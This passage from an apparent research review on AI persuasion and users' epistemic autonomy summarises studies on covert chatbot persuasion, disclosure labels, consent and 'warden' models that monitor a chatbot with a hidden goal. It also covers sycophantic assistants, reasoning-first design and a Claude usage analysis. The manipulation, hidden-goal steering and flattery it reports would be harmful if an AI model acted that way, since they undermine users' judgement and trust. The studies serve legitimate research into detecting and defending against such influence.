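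The two studies do not really conflict, because they measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked people again about the same acts that a chatbot had argued over, whereas Rahman and colleagues measured general priorities after a new task. Neither group found a lasting change in anyone's general values. But a temporary shift can still affect a decision made soon after the conversation, and a person who consults an assistant before every major decision may make all of them under that influence.

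### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers paid participants to discuss politics with a chatbot while no other message competed for their attention. This made participants unusually easy to reach, since people outside a study can ignore the chatbot or talk about something else.

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform resembling ChatGPT, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states spent a month getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

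Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale (12 points out of 100). When opinion is measured only by whether participants supported a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted a net 21% of them towards the chatbot's side, and the covert arguments about 1%. The open conversation's effect can therefore look moderate or dramatic depending on the unit.

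Covert persuasion did poorly partly because the chatbot seldom raised the subject. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations and never mentioned it to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade, even after the researchers added features that steered everyone towards economics. When it did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More exposure did not seem to help, since people whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income were no more persuaded. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as somewhat more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried covert persuasion might lose customers.

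Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. Their study is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change national opinion on a policy by slipping arguments into unrelated conversations. It is weaker evidence about the effect of slanted answers to users' questions. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to be positive about it. Participants' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

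### One conversation and many years

Experiments with a single conversation could also understate the influence of an assistant that someone uses for decades. Suppose each persuasive conversation adds 10 points and 40% of any effect survives to the next month, roughly as Hackenburg and colleagues found. With one such conversation a month, the effect would climb to about 17 points after each conversation and fall to about 7 before the next. Repetition would then sustain a shift without making it grow forever. But this assumes that later conversations work as well as the first and that the effect fades at a steady rate, and researchers have not tested either assumption over years.

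How often such conversations happen matters just as much. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, and politics, public policy or social issues in about 6%. If only one user in a hundred has a conversation that shifts their opinion by 10 points, the average shift across all users is 0.1 points. Questions about values may come up more often than elections, since they arise whenever people ask for advice about work or family.

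Longer studies are beginning to appear. *Talk2AI* (2026), for example, provides data from 770 Italian adults who discussed one topic with an AI in each of four weeks. But even these studies are very short compared with a transition that could last decades.

### Limits at the source

Since post-training can make models much more persuasive, one option is to forbid developers to train models on how well they change people's minds. Vargiu and Nai similarly suggest regulating how companies train and optimise models, and requiring them to be open about the goals of post-training. But anyone can download a small model and train it for persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, or skip the training and tell a model to use more facts. The newer GPT-4o became more persuasive through post-training whose aims OpenAI has not explained, so a ban on deliberate persuasion training might miss the most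 important cases.

The limit still seems worthwhile for the largest providers. The hard part of persuasion is getting people to listen, and these companies already have an audience, unlike someone running a model on a laptop. The limit would work better if it applied to how persuasive a model is, whatever the developer intended, but then it would also penalise assistants for being informative.

Another option is to restrict the use of personal data so that an AI cannot tailor its arguments to the individual. The experiments give little support for this as a defence against persuasion, because it would reduce an effect of 8.9 points by only 0.4. However, the experiments used only a few facts about each person, and an assistant with years of someone's conversations might know far better what would persuade them. There may also be good privacy reasons for the restriction.

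In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (2025), law professor Martin Skladany proposes "datarails", a legal ban on training AI on behavioural economics and neuroscience. The ban would cover research on topics such as framing effects, loss aversion, herd behaviour and how time pressure affects decisions. Skladany argues that rules about a model's output are not enough because they cannot catch every harmful reply, and that a model would be less able to exploit weaknesses it had never learned about.

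However, models do not appear to need this knowledge to change opinions. Facts changed opinions better than psychological techniques did, and *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) argues that models can persuade people without planning around what is in their minds. A system that learns from the results of its conversations could also discover people's weaknesses by trial and error, without any training on psychology. Skladany's proposal looks somewhat better for limiting influence on behaviour, since techniques such as getting people to plan when and how they will act produced about 5 percentage points more petition signatures than information did. But a persuader could describe those techniques in a prompt. The ban would also harm users, because an assistant with no knowledge of framing or loss aversion could not warn them that an advertisement was exploiting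 these effects.

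## Experiments on warning people and asking their consent

Warnings about AI persuasion rely on listeners to allow for it and don't change the models themselves. Experiments suggest that telling people only that the speaker is an AI does little to reduce persuasion, while telling them what the AI is trying to make them believe can reduce it substantially.

### Knowing that the speaker is an AI

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. Although 92.0% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant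 difference to how much people's support changed. The AI label changed the effect by about 0.1 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out a difference of more than about 2 points either way. The label called the AI an expert, so a plainer label might have made people more sceptical.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for conversations. GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, whether the researchers had described GPT-4o as an AI or as an "expert". Some people in the "expert" group suspected they were talking to an AI, but excluding them didn't change the result.

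*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations about COVID-19 reduced confidence in conspiracy theories by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among people who thought they were talking to a human. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people have become warier of AI, especially on personal matters such as health. If so, labels may have more effect in future. But the label in this experiment was a poor safeguard, because it made the conversations less effective at correcting false beliefs.

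Labels can also make false claims more believable. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of AI-written social media posts about health. A red label saying that AI wrote the post lowered ratings of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised ratings of misinformation by about 0.7, possibly because people think of machines as objective. The experiment used only four false posts, and the researchers note that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the West, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Still, the label gives no information about whether a post is true, so it is not very surprising that it can push belief in the wrong direction.

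Labels work better on images than on written arguments. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in what an AI-generated image implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph persuades partly by seeming to record a real event, while the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

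Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the two kinds of notice. 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot in July 2026, a week before an EU rule on telling people that they are talking to an AI took effect. The survey introduced the chatbot as outreach from a campaign. The chatbot was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the notices on the survey page differed.

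| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---:|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A label before and during the chat saying that it was an AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The notice of intent stated that the chatbot was meant to change the reader's opinion, named the position it would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. Adding this notice to the label reduced persuasion by about 6.8 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 issues, but half of the persuasion remained despite the notice.

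The label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label even remembered seeing one. But the chatbot's purpose was new to them, and it affects how much its arguments are worth. A speaker who picks facts to win someone over may have left out equally good facts on the other side.

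Participants who saw the notice of intent argued back more in their heads, thought the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, though they were not significantly angrier. The notice seems to have worked by making people think harder about what they read, which is encouraging for epistemic autonomy. However, the experiment did not measure whether their opinions ended up better founded, and some of them may have discounted good arguments too heavily.

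The notice combined several pieces of information, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The researchers also chose issues on which AI had previously been persuasive. A dishonest organisation could write a misleading notice, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such notices to be binding and open to audit. People who saw the notice found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. An honest campaign, such as a health agency using a chatbot to promote vaccination, might meet the same reaction.

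Shoppers seem less responsive to this kind of notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". On an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot promoted those books. When the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and marked those products "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than without the warning and labels. Perhaps people choosing a novel don't much mind who paid for the recommendation if the book appeals to them.

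Notices of intent are best suited to open persuasion, because there is an obvious place to put them. Open persuasion may also be the more important kind to address. Velez and colleagues conclude from their eight-week experiment that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate.

### Warnings before and during a conversation

A warning may not need to name the AI's aim. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warnings that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, these warnings cut persuasion by about 48%. The absolute reduction was 1.8 points in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way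 the chatbot would argue, but this made no detectable difference. A general warning is useful because it doesn't require the chatbot's owner to disclose anything.

A general warning has the drawback of applying equally to honest and slanted systems. Trust in AI did not fall significantly in these experiments, but Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people became harder to persuade of true claims. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* gives some reason to worry that they might. When people came to see a chatbot as politically biased, it was less able to talk them out of misconceptions, and they became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

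Inoculation shows people weakened examples of manipulation and aims to help them recognise it later without becoming more suspicious in general. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961, and proposes using it to prepare people for AI. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation improved people's judgement of information without making them distrust everything. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a similar benefit from teaching people the strategies behind misinformation. But most of this evidence concerns fixed content such as posts and headlines, and a chatbot can change its approach when one fails.

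Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested advance briefings and live warnings on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation. The chatbot's script included tricks such as flattery and favouring a brand. People with no protection followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly reduce this, but short warnings from a separate AI when it detected a trick lowered the figure to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to each warning, it was 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either other figure. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate benefits.

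*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* found a larger effect. Its 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. Half of them used an interface that warned them after the third reply, marked each manipulative reply and explained the trick on request. That half moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 for the others.

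The interface could do this because it had access to the chatbot's plan for each reply, which a real manipulator would not share. When the researchers tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, an AI classifier barely agreed with human judges, and two human judges agreed only moderately with each other. The 12-point reduction is therefore best read as an estimate of what accurate warnings could achieve if someone built a reliable detector.

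All of these experiments tested warnings in a single session. Research on computer security suggests that people stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly, although varying the warnings' appearance slows this effect. Over a transition lasting decades, people could come to dismiss a notice attached to every conversation without reading it, as they do with cookie banners.

### What valid consent would need

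Consent goes further than a warning because it lets the person decide whether the persuasion happens. To consent validly, a person needs to know what the persuasion is meant to change and how strong its influence is. They also need a real alternative and the ability to withdraw. A system far more persuasive than any human would make each of these conditions hard to meet.

Even an AI system's developers may not know its aim, since training can produce manipulative behaviour that nobody asked for. Users have difficulty judging how persuasive it is because most of their experience is with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue (2026)* suggests that this experience is already misleading. A company could tell users how much a conversation typically shifts people's views, much as a surgeon quotes a success rate. The notices tested by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and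 by Orchinik and Rand included no such figure, so the effect of providing one is unknown.

To have a real alternative, people would probably need to be offered the same assistant with the persuasion turned off. If refusing meant losing the assistant, many people would accept almost any terms, particularly if they needed it for work. The experiments provide little evidence of how people would choose. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, only 15 of the 1,025 people who saw either notice left before the chat began, but the survey required participants to chat.

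Anyone can close a chat window, but that does not remove a belief the conversation has already produced. In the e-book experiment, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and roughly a third kept the book. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted the sponsored titles. Many of those who kept their book may simply have liked it. But as with Bob and the conspiracy theories, the person deciding whether to undo the influence has already been changed by it.

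The most serious problem is that the system could argue its user into consenting. Suppose an assistant asks a woman whether it may try to change her mind about having children, and she says no. Over the following weeks it remarks that thoughtful people like to hear the other side, that she could stop at any time, and that she has sounded less sure lately. All of this may be true. Eventually she agrees. She knew the assistant's aim and was free to refuse, but her agreement came from the kind of influence it was supposed to authorise. Asking her to consent to being asked would not solve the problem, because the assistant could influence that decision in the same way.

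A better rule would require someone other than the assistant to ask for consent, in fixed wording, and would bar the assistant from raising the subject again after a refusal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice partly met this standard, because the survey page displayed it and the chatbot did not know which notice a participant had seen. A commercial assistant might know about the notice and tell users it was a formality. Companies also shouldn't treat continued use as agreement. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* makes this point about ordinary conversation, and adds that a protective interface might reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system.

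### Protecting the decision to consent

*Artificial Influence (2023)* considered prohibition, identifying AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies, and concluded that none would be fully effective. Ways to protect consent will probably be imperfect too. Researchers have tested a second AI that flags persuasion. Consent before exposure, cooling-off periods and trusted third parties are still proposals, and there is only indirect evidence for or against them.

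With consent before exposure, people would decide before first using an assistant which subjects it may argue about. The woman in the example could have ruled out the question of children before the assistant could influence her. This would protect her decision well at first, but she might later have good reasons to reopen it, and a permanent refusal would lock in her earlier view. She could let the permission or refusal expire every few years and renew it with someone else's help. But by then she would have used the assistant for years, and it might have influenced her in other ways.

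Cooling-off periods are more promising for single decisions, such as signing a contract or changing a will. Most of the persuasive effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had faded after a month, so a delay of that length could remove much of the influence. The delay would help less if the assistant kept arguing during it, and would not help if the effect lasted, as it did for two weeks in Teng and colleagues' study of moral judgements. Changes in values rarely involve a formal decision, so it is unclear when the waiting period would begin.

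A trusted third party could be an auditor who checks that a notice of intent is true, or a friend who must agree before the assistant raises a sensitive subject. An auditor can inspect instructions and training records that the user never sees. A friend knows the user better, but may use the same assistant and have absorbed the same views.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings from a second AI in a study of 120 people. Participants made decisions such as whom to hire and where to invest, with advice from a chatbot that sometimes had a hidden goal. For half of them, a "warden" model read the conversation and sent the user private warnings, but could not block anything. When the chatbot had a hidden goal, it succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. Unlike the *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* interface, the warden saw only the conversation.

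The warden was also a weaker model than the chatbot it monitored. In simulations where AI models played the users, wardens much less capable than the persuader still reduced its success by an average of 21.2 percentage points. During a long transition, people might therefore be able to rely on an older, better-understood system to monitor a newer one. But a superhuman persuader would be far more capable than these chatbots, and might learn to influence people in ways that a weaker model does not recognise.

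The warden's false alarms were a problem. When the chatbot was honest, the warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the decision the chatbot was helping them towards. In the hiring task, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Participants still rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5. A warden that people trust and that changes their decisions is also persuading them, so they would need some assurance about its aims too. If the warden and the assistant came from different companies, they would at least be less likely to have the same slant.

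## Experiments on assistants that make users reason for themselves

Warnings and wardens leave the assistant itself unchanged. Developers could instead design assistants that help users reason rather than simply giving them conclusions. Such an assistant might ask for the user's view first, pose questions, present the strongest opposing case, say how uncertain it is, or delay its answer. Some of these methods have worked in experiments, mostly on tasks with correct answers. But people don't reliably prefer assistants that help them think, and they tend to like ones that flatter them.

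### One question and two replies

Suppose a woman asks whether it would be wrong to move her father into a care home when he has asked to stay in his own house. An answer-first assistant replies that it would not be wrong, because his safety matters most, and adds advice on choosing a home. The reply may be right, and she may be relieved. But it also settles the hardest part of her question, how much her father's wishes should count against his safety, and she may not notice.

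A reasoning-first assistant asks which way she is leaning and why. She is leaning towards the home because he fell twice last winter. The assistant then gives the best case against her view, which is that he may understand the risk of another fall and prefer it to losing his house. It estimates that risk, says how rough the estimate is, and points out that no estimate can settle whose judgement of the risk should count. If she still wants its opinion after thinking this over, it gives one.

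*The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) explains why stating uncertainty matters. Language models express recollections, inferences and guesses in the same confident prose, so readers can't tell which they are getting. A person may also take a model's agreement with their hunch as evidence, although both could be wrong. The paper proposes interfaces that show uncertainty and disagreements, but doesn't test them.

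Reasoning-first replies also have risks. A sycophantic assistant that asks for the user's view learns what to agree with. Questions can also steer people, as when "How would you feel if he fell and nobody found him?" presents an argument for the care home as a question.

### Making people stop and think

A "cognitive forcing function" is a design feature that makes people think before they can continue, such as a checklist in an operating theatre. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several on 199 US adults, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately, while others first faced a forcing function, such as a wait during which they could form their own view.

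| How people chose | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI's wrong advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| With immediate AI advice | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| With AI advice and a forcing function | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think did not make them less accurate overall, and it more than tripled how often they answered correctly when the AI was wrong. People without AI still did much better on those questions. The forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice.

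The benefit may also be uneven. Participants had to find the right ingredient and choose a replacement for it. On the harder task of getting both right when the AI was wrong, forcing raised success from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thought. Among people who enjoy it less, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so this is only weak evidence of inequality. Such inequality would matter during a long transition because a safeguard that mostly helped people who already like to think would leave many others exposed.

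Assistants now produce long drafts and plans, which are harder to check than a single piece of advice. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for tasks such as analysing product reviews. One group first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second answered questions about how the result would change if one step were different, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort.

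Combining the two kinds of question seemed useless or even harmful. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, asking more of users did not clearly help either, so designers can't assume that users who put in more effort will think better.

### Questions and explanations that teach

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically sound. For some participants, an AI rephrased the information behind its verdict as a question. These participants were better at spotting flawed logic than those who received an explanation or no feedback.

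However, the system in this experiment was always correct. Questions from a mistaken or slanted system might lead people astray as effectively as questions from a correct one can lead them to the right answer. People might even be less suspicious of a conclusion they felt they had reached themselves. Nobody has an answer key for the care home question, so neither the woman nor the developer could easily tell whether the system was mistaken or slanted. Microsoft's design guidance *AI-framed questioning* cites the experiment and recommends putting questions beside AI output. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and tells developers to test them on their actual users.

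Explanations can work too if they address the mistake a person is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that predicted what a person would choose and explained why its own choice was different. In an experiment with 628 people, this improved their ability to decide without help more than ordinary explanations did, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. To explain things this way, an assistant needs to know how its user thinks and where they go wrong, and that knowledge could also help it manipulate them.

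### What students could do afterwards

The best evidence that an assistant's design affects people's own abilities comes from a school trial. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students different ways to practise mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, and covered about 15% of the term's curriculum in four 90-minute sessions. One group used textbooks and notes, another used a plain version of GPT-4 that resembled ChatGPT, and a third used a version with instructions designed to protect learning.

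Practice grades were 48% higher with the plain version than in the textbook group, and 127% higher with the guarded one. When the researchers then took the AI away, students who had practised with the plain version scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. They had relied on it too heavily, and their good practice grades had hidden how little they were learning. The guarded version largely prevented this loss, which is valuable but much less impressive than its practice grades suggest.

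*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports a similar benefit from the design of an AI-supported mentoring programme for disadvantaged students. The programme did not let the AI supply answers and focused on strategy and reflection. The results suggest that AI can help students manage their own learning under those conditions.

Schools are an unusually favourable setting for assistants that make users reason for themselves. Mathematics has right answers, so researchers could measure what the students had lost. The school could also decide which version students used, whereas most adults choose their own assistant.

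### What people prefer

In *To Trust or to Think*, participants rated whether they would like to use each system often. The average was 3.62 out of 5 for AI with forcing functions and 3.78 for AI without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having no AI scored lowest, at 3.13. Participants did find the forcing versions significantly more complex, but the ratings suggest a milder reaction than Ghosh and colleagues and many others describe when they say that people find the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome.

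A bigger problem is that people's ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. In the same experiment, participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse on the questions it got wrong. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study considered the questions about changing a step more helpful, but the questions about assumptions worked better, so a developer who relied on user ratings would have chosen the less effective version.

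The evidence on sycophancy is stronger. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models supported the writer in 51% of cases on average.

In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In this experiment and two others about imagined conflicts, participants rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

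The conflict experiment compared two AIs with each other, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off consulting neither. It also measured willingness to apologise, not actual apologies. Simple fixes look unpromising, because in the experiments with imagined conflicts the effect was much the same whether the reply was warm or neutral, and whether participants thought it came from an AI or a person. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

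### Why competition works against reasoning-first design

Suppose two companies offer equally capable assistants. When the woman asks about her father, one assistant asks for her view and then argues against it. The other tells her she is a caring daughter and is doing the right thing. She will probably enjoy the second conversation more and rate it higher. If the first assistant would have led her to a better decision, she may not learn this for years, if ever.

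Companies train assistants on such ratings and on how often people return, which pushes the assistants towards agreement. A company that refuses to train this way risks losing customers to one that does. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, and that outside regulation or accountability may be necessary.

Competition doesn't rule out demanding assistants altogether, since people pay for language lessons and personal trainers. Employers and schools may also want assistants that keep people's skills sharp, because they are worse off when those skills decline. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* imagines future assistants that help users with broad goals such as becoming smarter. Someone with such a goal might welcome difficult questions but, like Diana avoiding exercise, turn them off whenever they were tired. A short delay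 before the questions turned off could help, provided people could still get a direct answer in an emergency.

### Norms that developers write down

Developers can write a commitment to protect users' judgement into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec are two such documents, both written in ordinary language. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary language is a weak basis for such commitments, because the model has to interpret vague principles and developers have to keep patching them as they fail in new situations.

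In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution closely inspired by Claude's and tested whether it could shape models from the start of training. One article requires support for "people's capacity to form their own well-reasoned beliefs". It favours presenting several perspectives, encouraging people to check claims for themselves and being clear about uncertainty. It opposes propaganda, undisclosed nudging and "epistemic paternalism". The opposition to paternalism may conflict with assistants designed to make users reason first, because withholding an answer for the user's own good is arguably paternalistic. A separate article on manipulation allows influence through evidence and sound argument but not through psychological weaknesses.

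Minder and colleagues added short comments reflecting the constitution's values to about 10% of their models' training documents. Models trained on these comments from the start of pretraining (the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text) followed the constitution better on a multiple-choice test than models trained on them only in the last stage of pretraining. They also chose risky actions less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The difference on those dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model and 19 for a larger one.

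These results concern the constitution as a whole, so it is unclear how much the models learned about epistemic autonomy. The instructions for writing the comments listed common cases such as violence, hate speech and sexual content, but none for the article on epistemic autonomy. Values learned early might better withstand commercial pressure later. But the study used example conversations for its later training, so it does not show whether the values would survive training on users' ratings.

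### Testing how assistants behave

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether models support human agency, which they define as people's capacity to shape their own future through their actions. They used AI to write 3,000 messages from imaginary users, 500 for each of six behaviours. Another AI scored the replies of 25 models against a list of faults, and the average scores were low.

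| Desired behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Weighs an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, against an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph that includes one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and intends to act on the answer | 39.2% |
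| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the model become, for example, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

When users asked for guidance without the answer, models typically gave a detailed explanation that ended with the answer. When users asked models to make a major life decision for them, models usually expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do. Anthropic's models scored highest on leaving important decisions to the user, at 59.5%, while xAI's scored 17.8%. But Anthropic's models scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%.

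That last score is a better measure of whether a model respects a user's stated preference than of whether it helps the user think about that preference. The test rewards a model for accepting the user's unusual value and acting on it. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values to avoid the complications of politics and religion and to keep safety filters from interfering. But a reasoning-first assistant might well ask someone why palindromes matter more to them than money, and the test could count that as steering.

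People disagree about what supports agency. The 468 people who scored a sample of the replies agreed only weakly with one another. The AI judge's scores agreed with their average more closely than individual people's scores did, so the judge is a reasonable stand-in for the average opinion, though that opinion may be wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

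Behaviour tests help researchers compare models and notice when a new version gets worse. For example, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. All 25 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current assistants, but they show that newer models aren't always better at supporting agency.

A behaviour test can't show how an assistant affects its users. A student given a well-chosen guiding question might work out the answer, demand it, or switch to a different assistant. Bastani and colleagues could tell whether their guarded tutor helped only because they tested the students without it. Each test in HumanAgencyBench also covers a single reply, so a model could score well and still weaken a user's judgement over months of conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues call for longer simulated conversations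 and randomised trials with real people.

### Assistants that guard a user's values

An assistant could also keep track of what its user cares about and help them stay true to it. Edelman and colleagues call this a value-stewardship agent. They worry that assistants will otherwise narrow people's values to whatever is easy to measure. Someone who says they want to live healthily might mean that they enjoy being active, but an assistant might focus on their blood test results until the person did too.

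To avoid this, the agent would record what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, in a form that the person could inspect and dispute. The paper describes how Klingefjord and colleagues tried a version of this method with AI interviews. They asked Americans how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some participants began with a directive, such as telling her what the Bible says, but on reflection they cared about things like whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience. The researchers then built a shared map of values from participants' judgements about which values were wiser, and 89% of participants considered the process and the result fair.

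This is an encouraging way to find common ground, but participants' approval does not show that the interviews left their values intact. The AI that asked the questions could have influenced the answers it recorded. Edelman and colleagues say that reliably telling genuine moral help from subtle manipulation is one of the open problems.

A steward that guarded values too faithfully would lock them in, as an AI that served Bob's original values might. Edelman and colleagues want the agent to distinguish growth from drift, and suggest that it could help users develop their moral views. But that requires a theory of what counts as moral improvement, and deferral is supposed to leave that question open.

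A more modest steward would only report changes. Suppose the woman had once told it that her father should decide where he lives, and a year later she was arguing that his safety came first. It could show her both statements and ask whether she had meant to change her mind. This would help her notice the shift, as Buijsman and colleagues require. She would still judge the change by her new values, but with her earlier reasons in front of her, in her own words. The record would be safer if it were kept where the assistant could not edit it.

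## Usage records and surveys that could reveal shifts in values

A record of a person's earlier views could help them notice that their views have changed. To notice a change across a population, researchers need records of how people ordinarily use AI and yearly surveys of their values. Neither comes from an experiment, so it is harder to tell what caused a change.

### A week of conversations with Claude

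*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, and their two co-authors had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgements by pressuring them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about. Or it might distort their actions by drafting a public comment that misstates their position.

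Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured "potential", meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could cause such distortion. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. For value judgements, the rating was mild if the user occasionally asked for the assistant's opinion, moderate if they regularly used the assistant as a judge of right and wrong, and severe if they systematically handed moral judgement over to it. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

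| Potential distortion of | Example of a severe case | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 |
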